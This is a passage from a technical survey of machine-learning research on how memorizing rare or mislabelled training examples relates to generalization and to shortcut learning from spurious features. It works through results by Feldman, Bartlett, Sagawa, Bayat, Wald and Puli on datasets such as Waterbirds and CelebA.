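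Feldman turns this into an inequality:

expected error ≥ lowest possible expected error + τ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

A singleton is an example whose subpopulation appears only once in the training set, and τ is the average true frequency of such a subpopulation. Feldman works out the case of a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is at least 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A model that got all the singletons wrong would lose at least 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. If it guessed among ten equally common categories instead, it would get a tenth of them right and lose about 7 points. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%.

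The argument extends to some wrong labels. If the only aerial photograph of a cow in the training set is labelled "camel", no similar example contradicts the label, and memorizing it is still the best policy as long as most labels are right. Memorizing the label "camel" for an ordinary photograph of a cow is unnecessary and can do harm, because hundreds of similar photographs show what the label should be. Feldman suggests that wrong labels in standard benchmarks are rare and mostly on unusual examples, which would explain why developers have ended up with training methods that memorize so readily.

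How much memorization helps depends on two assumptions: the model cannot work out a rare kind from the common ones, and storing one example helps with others of the same kind. Li and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets, and that memorizing may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that storing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

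### Testing the long-tail argument

Testing the argument on real images requires knowing which training examples a network memorizes and which test examples benefit. Calculating the leave-one-out scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for each of two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories. About 70% of the networks were trained on any given training image, and the rest were not. The difference in accuracy between these two groups on that image estimates its memorization score, and the difference on a test image estimates the training image's influence on that test image.

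On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but some of the memorized images were mislabelled, and removing those should not have lowered accuracy. Feldman and Zhang inspected high-scoring images and found unusual examples, outliers and wrong labels, as the theory predicts.

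The theory also predicts that many memorized images help with only a few similar ones. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same category in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary much less. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on just one training image.

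Feldman and Zhang then removed all the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs and retrained the network. Removing these memorized images lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Where the influence was above 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs. The experiments are good evidence that memorizing rare examples improves accuracy on benchmarks, though the improvement may be smaller on newly collected images, which are less likely to have such close matches in the training set.

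### How a model can absorb a wrong label

The long-tail argument explains why a model might store a rare example, but not how it could store many wrong labels without damage. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) addresses this question for linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, which predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding the results. When there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights usually fit the data exactly, noise included. The paper studies the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent, the usual training method, finds if all the weights start at zero.

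To see how this can work, suppose a training set has 100 examples. Each has one core feature, equal to +1 or −1, and 10,000 incidental features, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01 at random. The target is the core feature plus a random error of typical size 1.

1. The core feature has a single weight, which cannot fit 100 separate errors. Training sets it close to its true value.
2. Suppose that one example's target is too high by 1. Training adds 0.01 to the weight of each incidental feature that is positive in this example and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others. Every feature then adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the prediction. The 10,000 features together add 1, and the model fits the wrong target.
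3. In a new input, about half of the incidental features have the opposite sign, so the contributions nearly cancel. They typically change the prediction by only about 0.01.
4. The model makes a similar adjustment for each of the 100 training examples. On a new input these partly cancel as well, and their combined effect is typically about 0.1.

The model has fitted errors of size 1 in its training data, but they shift its predictions on new inputs by only about 0.1. In squared error, the usual measure in regression, that shift is about 1% of the noise.

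Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

to the expected squared error. Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and R is the effective number of directions in which they vary only a little. In the numerical example, k is 1 and R is 10,000, so the bracket is 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02. The noise is harmless if R is much larger than n and k is much smaller. If there are only as many directions as examples, all with equal variance, the model has nowhere to put the noise, and the damage does not shrink as the dataset grows.

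The small variations must also be small in total. If each incidental feature in the example were ten times larger, the solution with the smallest weights would use those features to fit much of the signal as well as the noise. The weight on the core feature would be about half its true value, and predictions on new inputs would be less accurate.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether the same thing happens in deep networks. Arpit and colleagues had earlier seen hints of it on MNIST, where networks needed more capacity to reach their best performance when the data contained noise. They suggested that spare capacity lets a network fit noise without disturbing what it has learned from real data, but they found no such relationship between noise and capacity for random labels on CIFAR-10. Even for linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the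 result can differ greatly between Gaussian (bell-curve) data and other data for some ways of measuring the size of the weights.

Many researchers explain the success of deep networks by saying that training tends to find simple solutions among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model, however one defines it, with accuracy on new data. The theorem in classical theory concerns the simplicity of the whole class of models that the training method can produce. Feldman and Zhang object that in the settings where fitting noise is provably harmless, other methods do just as well without fitting it. These results therefore don't explain why developers should want models that fit everything, though the long-tail argument does offer a reason.

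### Good, bad and catastrophic memorization

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the outcome depends on the incidental features. The researchers trained models to learn a curve from noisy points. Each input contained the core feature, which determined the true height of the curve, and random features specific to that example. The researchers kept the noise in the targets the same and varied only the typical size of the random features. They trained every model until it fitted the noisy points almost exactly.

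With example-specific features of size 0.0001, the model learned the true curve, plus a narrow spike at each training point that reached the noisy target. A nearby input without those features got a prediction close to the true curve. This is benign overfitting, and Bayat and colleagues call it good memorization.

With features of size 0.001, the model fitted the same points but learned the curve only partly. The example-specific features were now large enough for the model to use them in place of the core feature. Bayat and colleagues call this bad memorization and connect it with "malign overfitting", in which training stops pushing the model to learn the real pattern because it has memorized the examples.

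Without example-specific features, the model's only input was the core feature. It could fit the noisy points only by bending the curve, so its predictions between those points were far off. Early stopping can generally prevent this.

The middle setting therefore gave the best result. This ranking fits the linear theory, in which a model needs some incidental variation to absorb noise but does worse with too much variation. The specific sizes apply only to this toy problem. Training error was close to zero in all three cases, so a developer would have needed other data to tell the models apart.

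### Harmless on average

These researchers all judge memorization by average error on new data from the training distribution. Feldman's inequality and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues both concern that average, and Feldman and Zhang measure accuracy on the benchmarks' usual test sets. A model can have a low average error on such data and still rely on a shortcut.

Suppose a model labels cows and camels by their backgrounds and memorizes the 50 exceptions in its training set. Its training error is 0%, and its error on an i.i.d. held-out set is about 5%, the same as for the background rule alone. By the usual standard of held-out error, memorizing the exceptions did no harm. But the model still gets every new exception wrong, just as the background rule does.

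A classifier that fits every label can still do well on the worst group. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a linear classifier with many more features than training examples. They change the loss so that the classifier must be much more confident on exceptions. With 950 ordinary photographs and 50 exceptions, their formula requires a score about 19 times as high on an exception as on an ordinary photograph. They prove that worst-group error can then become very small, however rare the exceptions are, and even if the classifier also fits some wrong labels.

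The proof requires the core feature to be at least as strong as the spurious one, and the developer has to know which training examples are exceptions. An alternative loss that only adds a fixed amount to each score can fail badly in the same setting. In this model, whether fitting every label harms the worst group depends on the training loss, and average error on i.i.d. data may not reveal the harm.

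## The view that shortcuts do harm when exceptions are memorized

A model that follows the background and memorizes the exceptions does no worse on i.i.d. held-out data than one that only follows the background. But memorization may also affect which features a model learns, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Bayat and colleagues develop this argument. They argue that a model relying only on a shortcut makes errors on the exceptions, and these errors push training towards the core feature. Memorizing the exceptions removes this push by eliminating the errors.

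### What the exceptions contribute to training

We can calculate the push for a simple classifier with one weight for the animal and one for the background. Suppose that both features are +1 or −1 and that the animal always matches the label. With logistic loss, the size of each training photograph's push on each weight equals the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label.

A model that uses only the background does best if it is 95% confident, because the background is right 95% of the time. At that confidence, each of the 950 ordinary photographs contributes a gradient of size 0.05 and each of the 50 exceptions contributes one of size 0.95, so each group totals 47.5. The two totals have opposite signs for the background's weight and cancel out. They have the same sign for the animal's weight and add up to 95, so training continues to raise that weight.

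If the model can also memorize and reaches 99% confidence in the right label for every photograph, the total force is only 10 and keeps shrinking as confidence grows. Training has then almost stopped, even if the model's weight on the animal is still too small to determine its answer for a new photograph of a cow on sand.

Memorizing the exceptions also turns the shortcut into a case of overfitting. The background rule's training error falls from 5 percentage points to 0, the gap between training and held-out error grows from 0 to 5, and the third part of its error stays at 45. The exceptions account for the entire 5-point gap.

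Errors on the exceptions often wouldn't be enough to change the rule even if the model didn't memorize them, though the argument assumes they would. In Li's two-feature model, the shortcut is the best available rule when the core feature is less reliable, and memorization plays no part. Sagawa and colleagues therefore start from reweighting, a training method that gives exceptions more influence by multiplying the loss on each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training set. In the cow-and-camel set, an exception then counts 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph, so the 50 exceptions together count as much as the other 950 photographs.

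Suppose some of the animals are partly hidden, so that a rule based on the animal gets 15% of photographs wrong. Under reweighting, the background rule has a weighted error of 50% and the animal rule has 15%, so a model too small to memorize should learn the animal rule. If a model can memorize everything, it can learn either rule and memorize the exceptions, which leaves no errors to reweight. Some other factor must then determine which rule it learns.

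### The cost of memorizing a photograph

In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, the size of the weights determines what the model learns. Each input has a core feature, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise, and a spurious feature, equal to the background (+1 or −1) plus much less noise. It also has many noise features, which are small random numbers that carry no information about the label. These play the same role as the incidental features in the theory of benign overfitting.

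With enough noise features, many sets of weights fit every label. Training with logistic loss and no regularization approaches the minimum-norm solution, up to an overall scale. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights among the sets that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Memorization adds to that sum.

1. With many noise features, those of any two photographs are almost uncorrelated. Adding a multiple of one photograph's noise features to the weights therefore changes the score of that photograph and hardly affects any other.
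2. Let S be the sum of the squares of one photograph's noise features. To raise its score by an amount r, training must add r/S times those features to the weights. This adds r²/S to the sum of squared weights.
3. The costs for different photographs add up, so the total grows with the number of memorized photographs.

If S = 10 and the background has a weight of 1, the 950 ordinary photographs score 1, as required. The 50 exceptions score −1, so each needs a rise of 2, which adds 4/10 to the total. The total is 1 + 50 × 0.4 = 21. An animal rule with a weight of 1 leaves 150 photographs to memorize, so its total is 1 + 150 × 0.4 = 61. The background rule is preferred because its total is lower.

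Removing 900 of the ordinary photographs leaves 50 ordinary ones and 50 exceptions. The background rule still leaves 50 photographs to memorize, and its total is still 21. The animal rule now leaves only 15, and its total is 7.

The true minimum may combine both features. If the animal rule's mistakes are spread evenly over the photographs, the minimum for the full set has a weight of 0.75 on the background and 0.22 on the animal, so the prediction follows the background whenever the two disagree. For the reduced set, the weights are 0 on the background and 0.64 on the animal.

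Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. A classifier that uses the spurious feature alone can have a squared norm (sum of squared weights) of at most

constant + constant × (number of exceptions) / S

while any classifier that uses the core feature alone has at least

constant × (number of training examples) / S

because a noisy core feature gets a fixed share of all examples wrong. When exceptions are rare enough, the first is smaller. Their theorem then gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a sufficiently overparameterized model. Without any noise features, a reweighted classifier can get below one quarter on equally skewed data.

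The theorem assumes extremely skewed data, with at least 100 exceptions and at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, which means more than 200,000 training examples. Simulations show the same pattern on much less skewed data. With 3,000 examples, a tenth of them exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise or made the groups equal in size, large models had the lowest worst-group error. Larger models therefore did harm only when the data combined an informative spurious feature with rare exceptions.

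### Why extra weight on the exceptions wears off

The minimum-norm solution must give every example a score of at least 1, whatever weights a developer puts on the losses. Reweighting therefore leaves the final classifier unchanged.

The same effect appears during training. When a model fits an example with a score of s, the logistic loss is close to e^(−s). Multiplying this loss by 19 has the same effect as subtracting 2.94 from the score, since e^2.94 is about 19. An exception given 19 times the weight therefore needs a score about 3 points higher to reach the same loss. This is a large difference when typical scores are around 2, but unregularized training keeps raising all scores without limit, and 3 points hardly matter once scores reach 1,000.

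Bayat and colleagues illustrate this with 100 points in two dimensions, where reweighting some points changed the path of training but not the solution it reached. *Contextures* (2025) extends the conclusion to methods that adjust the weights during training, finding that they produce models too similar to ERM models to improve on them. All these results concern models trained until they fit every training example, which strong regularization or early stopping can prevent.

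Removing ordinary photographs works differently. Each one that goes takes its requirement with it, so the core rule has fewer photographs to memorize.

### Wide networks on CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of size in a real network by training ResNet10, a small image network, on CelebA with reweighting and making it up to 96 times as wide. The narrowest version could not fit the training set, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The wide versions fitted every training image and had lower average test error, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%.

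On Waterbirds, they trained a simpler classifier on top of a fixed network and varied the number of random features it used. With 90 features, worst-group error was 26.6%. Among models that fitted the whole training set, the lowest worst-group error was 42.4%. Ordinary training without reweighting had an error of about 44%, so reweighting lost nearly all its benefit once models fitted the whole training set, as the theory predicts.

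Ordinary training also did badly in small models. On CelebA, its worst-group error was above 50% at every width. The results therefore show that memorization can undo a correction that works in smaller models, not that larger models rely more on shortcuts in general. Without such a correction, a few exceptions may have too little influence to keep the model from learning the shortcut, whether or not it memorizes them.

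Subsampling, which randomly discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest one, gave much better results. It kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted network, which was trained on all the data. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures.

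Whether it is worth discarding over 95% of the data depends on the setting. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, cites later work in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset gave more robust models than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found the opposite when retraining only a network's last layer on classes of unequal size. In synthetic experiments, reweighting and discarding data both equalized the error across classes, but reweighting had much lower error. The argument against reweighting depends on the model interpolating its training data, which a last layer with few parameters for the amount of data may be unable to do.

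### A perfect core feature that the model ignores

In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, training favors the shortcut because the core feature is noisy and relying on it would require more memorization. They acknowledge that the reason may differ in real data, where an accurate rule based on the core feature may exist but be more complex. Bayat and colleagues study a case in which the core feature is perfectly reliable but small in scale, so the model learns it slowly. The spurious feature matches the label in only 90% of their training examples, but it is five times as large.

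They trained a classifier on such data with and without example-specific features, which are the noise features here. In both cases, it first learned the spurious feature and classified the ordinary examples correctly. Without example-specific features, the remaining errors then made it shift to the core feature, and it eventually classified new exceptions correctly. With those features, it memorized the exceptions instead, and its training loss went to zero while it still relied on the spurious feature.

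Their theorem describes the limit of a very large training set and a vanishing penalty on the weights. A linear classifier reaches perfect training accuracy in both cases, but its predictions on new examples differ:

- If the example-specific features shrink to zero, the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1.
- If they keep a fixed size and are numerous enough, and the spurious feature is large enough, the probability that the prediction follows the spurious feature approaches 1.

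In the second case, the classifier gets every new exception wrong, so its error is 50% on data where the spurious feature is wrong half the time.

The minimum-norm arithmetic shows roughly how much room for memorization this takes in a finite dataset. Suppose the animal is now a perfect feature of size 1 and the background is a feature of size 5, again with 950 ordinary photographs and 50 exceptions. The model relies mainly on the background only if S is greater than about 220. With 5 exceptions, the threshold falls to about 21. A perfect core feature requires no memorization, so the model favors the shortcut only when it can memorize the exceptions with very small weights.

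### Finding memorized exceptions in Waterbirds

If the account is right, real networks should memorize exceptions more than ordinary examples. Bayat and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with TRAK, a method that approximates leave-one-out scores without retraining the network for each photograph. After ordinary training, the scores were higher for birds on the unusual background. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy for the exceptions. It also reports that changing a network's answer on an exception required switching off fewer neurons than on an ordinary example.

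You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the parts of a network that store the exceptions. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, they found the channels with the largest loss gradients for each group and set up to three of them to zero. Training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points for the exceptions but by at most 2.15 points for the ordinary groups. Test accuracy on the exceptions stayed relatively stable, as one would expect if the channels mainly held information about particular training photographs.

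However, this network had memorized only some of the exceptions. It classified 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly in training and 35.7% in testing. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 69.6% and 57.0%. Memorization can account for the gap of about 12 points between training and testing in each group, but the network also misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water in training. These errors should have made it rely more on the bird's shape, but evidently their effect was too weak.

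### Training that allows for memorization

Bayat and colleagues propose memorization-aware training (MAT), which makes the model learn what a shortcut cannot explain. It has three steps.

1. Train two networks on random halves of the training set, using a method that encourages them to rely on shortcuts. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it has not seen, so that no prediction can come from memorizing the example.
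2. Convert these predictions into probabilities by checking how often each predicted label turns out to be right.
3. Train the main model with the logarithms of these probabilities added to its scores. Leave them out when using the model on new data.

Suppose the two networks have learned the background rule. They call a cow on sand a camel, and 95% of the photographs they call "camel" do show camels. When the main model is trained on a cow on sand, "camel" therefore starts with a lead of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, and the model has to overcome it by finding something else in the photograph. For a cow on grass, the right answer, "cow", starts with the lead. The model gains little by learning the background, because the added scores already supply that information.

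MAT doesn't need group labels for the training set, unlike group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Bayat and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the model identifies toxic comments. In the results below, all methods used group labels in a validation set to choose the best version of the model.

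| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, MAT | Average, ERM | Average, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.5% | 73.8% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

MAT had the highest worst-group accuracy on three of the four datasets, and two other methods reached slightly over 90% on Waterbirds. Without any group labels, MAT raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds, but by less than one percentage point on CivilComments.

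Memorization scores on Waterbirds were lower after MAT and more alike across groups. This fits the theory but doesn't show that less memorization caused the better accuracy. Learning the bird's shape reduces the need to memorize exceptions, so the cause could also run the other way. MAT gives a label a fixed advantage in points, which should matter less as the model's scores for the labels grow, just as reweighting does. Bayat and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improved, which may have preserved part of the effect.

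### When no interpolating method can avoid the shortcut

These results leave open whether a better training method could fit every example and still ignore the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no method can. They consider a learner with data from two environments, such as hospitals, that knows which environment each example comes from. Each input is the sum of three parts:

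label × core direction + label × θ × spurious direction + random noise

The number θ differs between environments. It is 1 in the first training environment and may be close to 0 in the second, in which case the spurious feature gives almost no information about the label there. When the classifier is deployed, θ can be anything from −1 to 1. A classifier is invariant if its predictions do not depend on the spurious direction.

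The theorem applies to any classifier that fits all the training data with any positive margin. When the inputs have enough dimensions and the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal, such a classifier almost certainly responds to the spurious direction at least as much as to the core direction. If θ then falls to −1, the spurious part cancels or outweighs the core part, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time.

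This happens because a learner has no information about directions in which the training examples do not vary, so it must build its classifier from the examples themselves. To fit the examples from the first environment, it must put enough weight on them, and each one contains the spurious direction. An invariant classifier that follows the core direction would also fit all the data, but many other classifiers fit equally well, and the data are not enough to identify the invariant one.

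Wald and colleagues show that giving up interpolation solves the problem in the same setting. Their method uses half the data to train a separate classifier for each environment. It then uses the other half to combine the two classifiers, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The first classifier then approximates the core direction plus the spurious direction, and the second approximates the core direction plus half the spurious direction. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves half the core direction and none of the spurious one. Memorization can't interfere with this second step because it fits only two numbers, the weights on the two classifiers.

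In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, five existing methods for ignoring spurious features did much better than ERM when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew and the methods began to fit all the data, their accuracy fell to that of ERM. The two-stage method stayed accurate. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues added a penalty for missing the positive class more often on one background than on the other. The penalty worked in small models but stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to interpolate. With the two-stage method, it reduced the difference in miss rates by an average of 20% at every size.

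### An interpolating method that avoids the shortcut

A few months before this proof, Behnia and colleagues published their analysis of the adjusted loss that requires much higher scores on exceptions, which Kini and colleagues had proposed in 2021. This loss can succeed where reweighting fails because it multiplies scores by a factor that depends on the group. The factor keeps its proportional effect as scores grow during long training, whereas a fixed number of added points would become negligible.

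In the earlier cow-and-camel case, S = 10 and the animal feature errs on 15% of photographs. If the classifier must now score 1 on ordinary photographs and 19 on exceptions, memorizing an exception adds far more to the squared norm than before, because the addition grows with the square of the rise in score. The minimum-norm solution gives the animal a weight of 2.16 and the background a weight of −1.34. The animal therefore decides every new photograph, although the classifier still fits all 1,000 training labels.

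Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error of such a classifier approaches zero as the number of features grows, provided that the total signal also grows fast enough. Their proof requires the number of features to exceed the square of the number of training examples, a condition they regard as technical rather than necessary. In simulations with 200 examples and equally strong core and spurious features, adding features made the error vanishingly small with the adjusted loss but did not reduce it with the additive version.

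The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Behnia and colleagues assume that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, whereas Wald and colleagues assume that the spurious signal is stronger. The learner in Behnia and colleagues' theorem also knows which individual examples are exceptions and can apply a stricter requirement to them, while the learner in Wald and colleagues' theorem knows only which environment each example came from. Interpolation therefore rules out invariance under some conditions but not all, and a developer who doesn't know how strong the two signals are cannot tell from a perfect fit to the training set which conditions apply.

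## The view that shortcuts come from what training learns first

The memorization account begins with a model that already relies on the background and has only the exceptions left to fit. Many researchers look for the cause earlier in training. Models learn some features sooner than others, and these researchers argue that a model comes to rely on a shortcut because the shortcut is easy to learn. On this view, memorization is a later result, since the model has to store the exceptions only if its rule gets them wrong.

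### Easy features and reliable features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. It measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A feature that separates two classes with one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in five bands, which takes four cuts.

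In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class showed a zero above a car, and the other showed a one above a truck. A network trained only on the photographs got 95.4% right. Four standard image networks trained on the full images reached 100% accuracy, but they used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

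Memorized exceptions cannot explain this result, because the digit and the photograph always agreed in training. For the same reason, no training example could have corrected the networks, so the experiment does not show what happens when a shortcut gives some wrong answers during training.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both gave evidence about the label. The square's colour was right 90% of the time. When the circle was larger than the square, the network relied on the circle's colour more than the best possible classifier would, even if that colour was less reliable than the square's. The result may help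 explain why the backgrounds of animal photographs, which often fill more of the image than the animal does, so often become shortcuts.

### When the spurious feature takes the lead

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the spurious feature to lead at the start of training:

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

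Here α is the share of training examples that follow the shortcut, and a feature's strength is how much it drives learning. Examples that follow the shortcut increase the model's reliance on the spurious feature and the exceptions reduce it, so the feature's strength is multiplied by α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. Every example increases reliance on the core feature, so its strength needs no such factor.

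If the background is twice as strong as the animal in the cow-and-camel set, where α is 0.95, the left side is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the right side is 1, so the background leads. For a cow on grass, both features raise the score for "cow", at a combined rate of 2.8. For a cow on sand, the animal raises the score and the background lowers it, so it changes at a rate of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The model therefore assigns a rising probability to "camel" for the cow on sand. With these strengths, the background would lead whenever more than 75% of the photographs followed the shortcut. If the two strengths were equal, it could never lead if there were any exceptions.

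Fazla and Hashemi prove that under this condition there is an early period when the expected loss is below log 2 (about 0.69) on ordinary examples and above it on exceptions. Assigning each label a probability of 50% gives a loss of log 2, so during this period the model is expected to do worse on exceptions than if it guessed. The proof applies to an idealized, very wide network and doesn't establish how long the period lasts. When a ResNet-50 was trained on Waterbirds, its output for landbirds on land grew much faster in response to the background alone than to the bird alone.

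### A perfect core feature and large margins

A model that learns a shortcut first need not keep relying on it. If the core feature determines the label exactly, the model can bring its training loss to zero by using that feature alone. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used data much like those of Bayat and colleagues to investigate why training often fails to produce such a model.

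Each input in the experiment has 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1). Another is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10. The other 298 are random noise. The shortcut has the same sign as the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples, which leaves about 100 exceptions. In the test set, it has the same sign as the label only 10% of the time.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these data with cross-entropy, which equals logistic loss for two classes. It classified every training example correctly but less than 40% of the test examples. After 100,000 passes through the training set, it still did no better than chance. Its test accuracy was about 90% on examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% on exceptions.

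The shortcut has a large early lead in this example. In a linear model, a feature's strength is the square of its size, so the left side of Fazla and Hashemi's condition is 100 × 0.8 = 80 and the right side is 1. But Puli and colleagues attribute the reliance on the shortcut to the minimum-norm solution, which training eventually approaches. An example's margin is its score in favour of the correct label, and for weights of a given size, this solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to add the same amount to a score. The solution therefore relies on the shortcut and fits the exceptions with the noise features.

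Puli and colleagues prove that this solution gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature if three conditions hold: exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough, and the noise features sufficiently outnumber the exceptions. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. The result can hold even when the model has fewer features than training examples, so they conclude that shortcut learning doesn't require overparameterization. But the result still requires ample capacity to memorize the exceptions. With the constants in their proof, it holds for a model with fewer features than examples only if there are more than 100 million training examples per exception. The theorem therefore shows that the effect is possible but gives little indication of when to expect it.

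The large-margin explanation also doesn't cover Puli and colleagues' own experiment. The minimum-norm calculation used earlier for Bayat and colleagues' data suggests that, with 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the shortcut would dominate the final solution only if there were more than about 460 noise features, and the experiment had 298. If this estimate is right, the large-margin solution would have favoured the core feature, and something else kept the classifier from reaching it. Perhaps the shortcut's early lead was too large for training to undo in 100,000 passes, which would make the order of learning more important than Puli and colleagues suggest.

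### Margin control

Puli and colleagues propose margin control, a family of losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold. One version adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score. Training then pulls all margins towards the same value instead of enlarging them indefinitely. With margin control, the linear classifier reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes.

In this experiment, a classifier that gives every example the same margin cannot be using the shortcut. A classifier that uses only the core feature produces equal margins. One that also used the shortcut would give ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions. To make the margins equal, the noise features would have to cancel the difference exactly on all 1,000 examples, which is impossible with only 298 weights to adjust.

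The success of margin control therefore fits both views. Margin control changes the solution that training moves toward, but it also prevents the classifier from using noise to memorize the exceptions, and the experiment cannot show which effect was responsible.

Puli and colleagues also tested four versions of margin control on larger networks that could interpolate the training data. In such networks, equal margins no longer guarantee that a model ignores the shortcut, but worst-group accuracy still improved with every version. It rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on CivilComments. Each figure is an average of two runs.

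### Smaller batches

Training usually computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and the batch size can affect which feature the network comes to rely on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. Pushes that lower the example's own loss become more common. In this model, the network eventually relies on the shortcut if every update uses the whole training set. With small batches, some batches contain enough examples pushing towards the core feature to lower those examples' loss, and the network eventually relies on the core feature.

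The proofs assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, but the paper also reports experiments on coloured MNIST digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the category in 90% of the training images. Smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour. In one comparison, accuracy on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images was 97.10% when each update used the whole training set and 98.06% with batches of 128. A rule based on colour alone would score about 90%, so both networks must have made considerable use of the digits' shapes.

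Both networks also fitted every training image, including the exceptions, which suggests that the optimizer can affect reliance on a shortcut even when models fit the training data equally well. Another result from the same experiments supports the memorization view. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour. The noise contained no information about the digits, but it gave the networks more incidental detail to use in memorizing exceptions.

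### Whether the shortcut adds information

The theoretical models behind the two views also make different assumptions about the data, which explains much of the apparent disagreement. In some models, the shortcut adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, while in others it adds none. One can find out which case applies by checking whether the shortcut still helps predict the label among examples with the same core feature.

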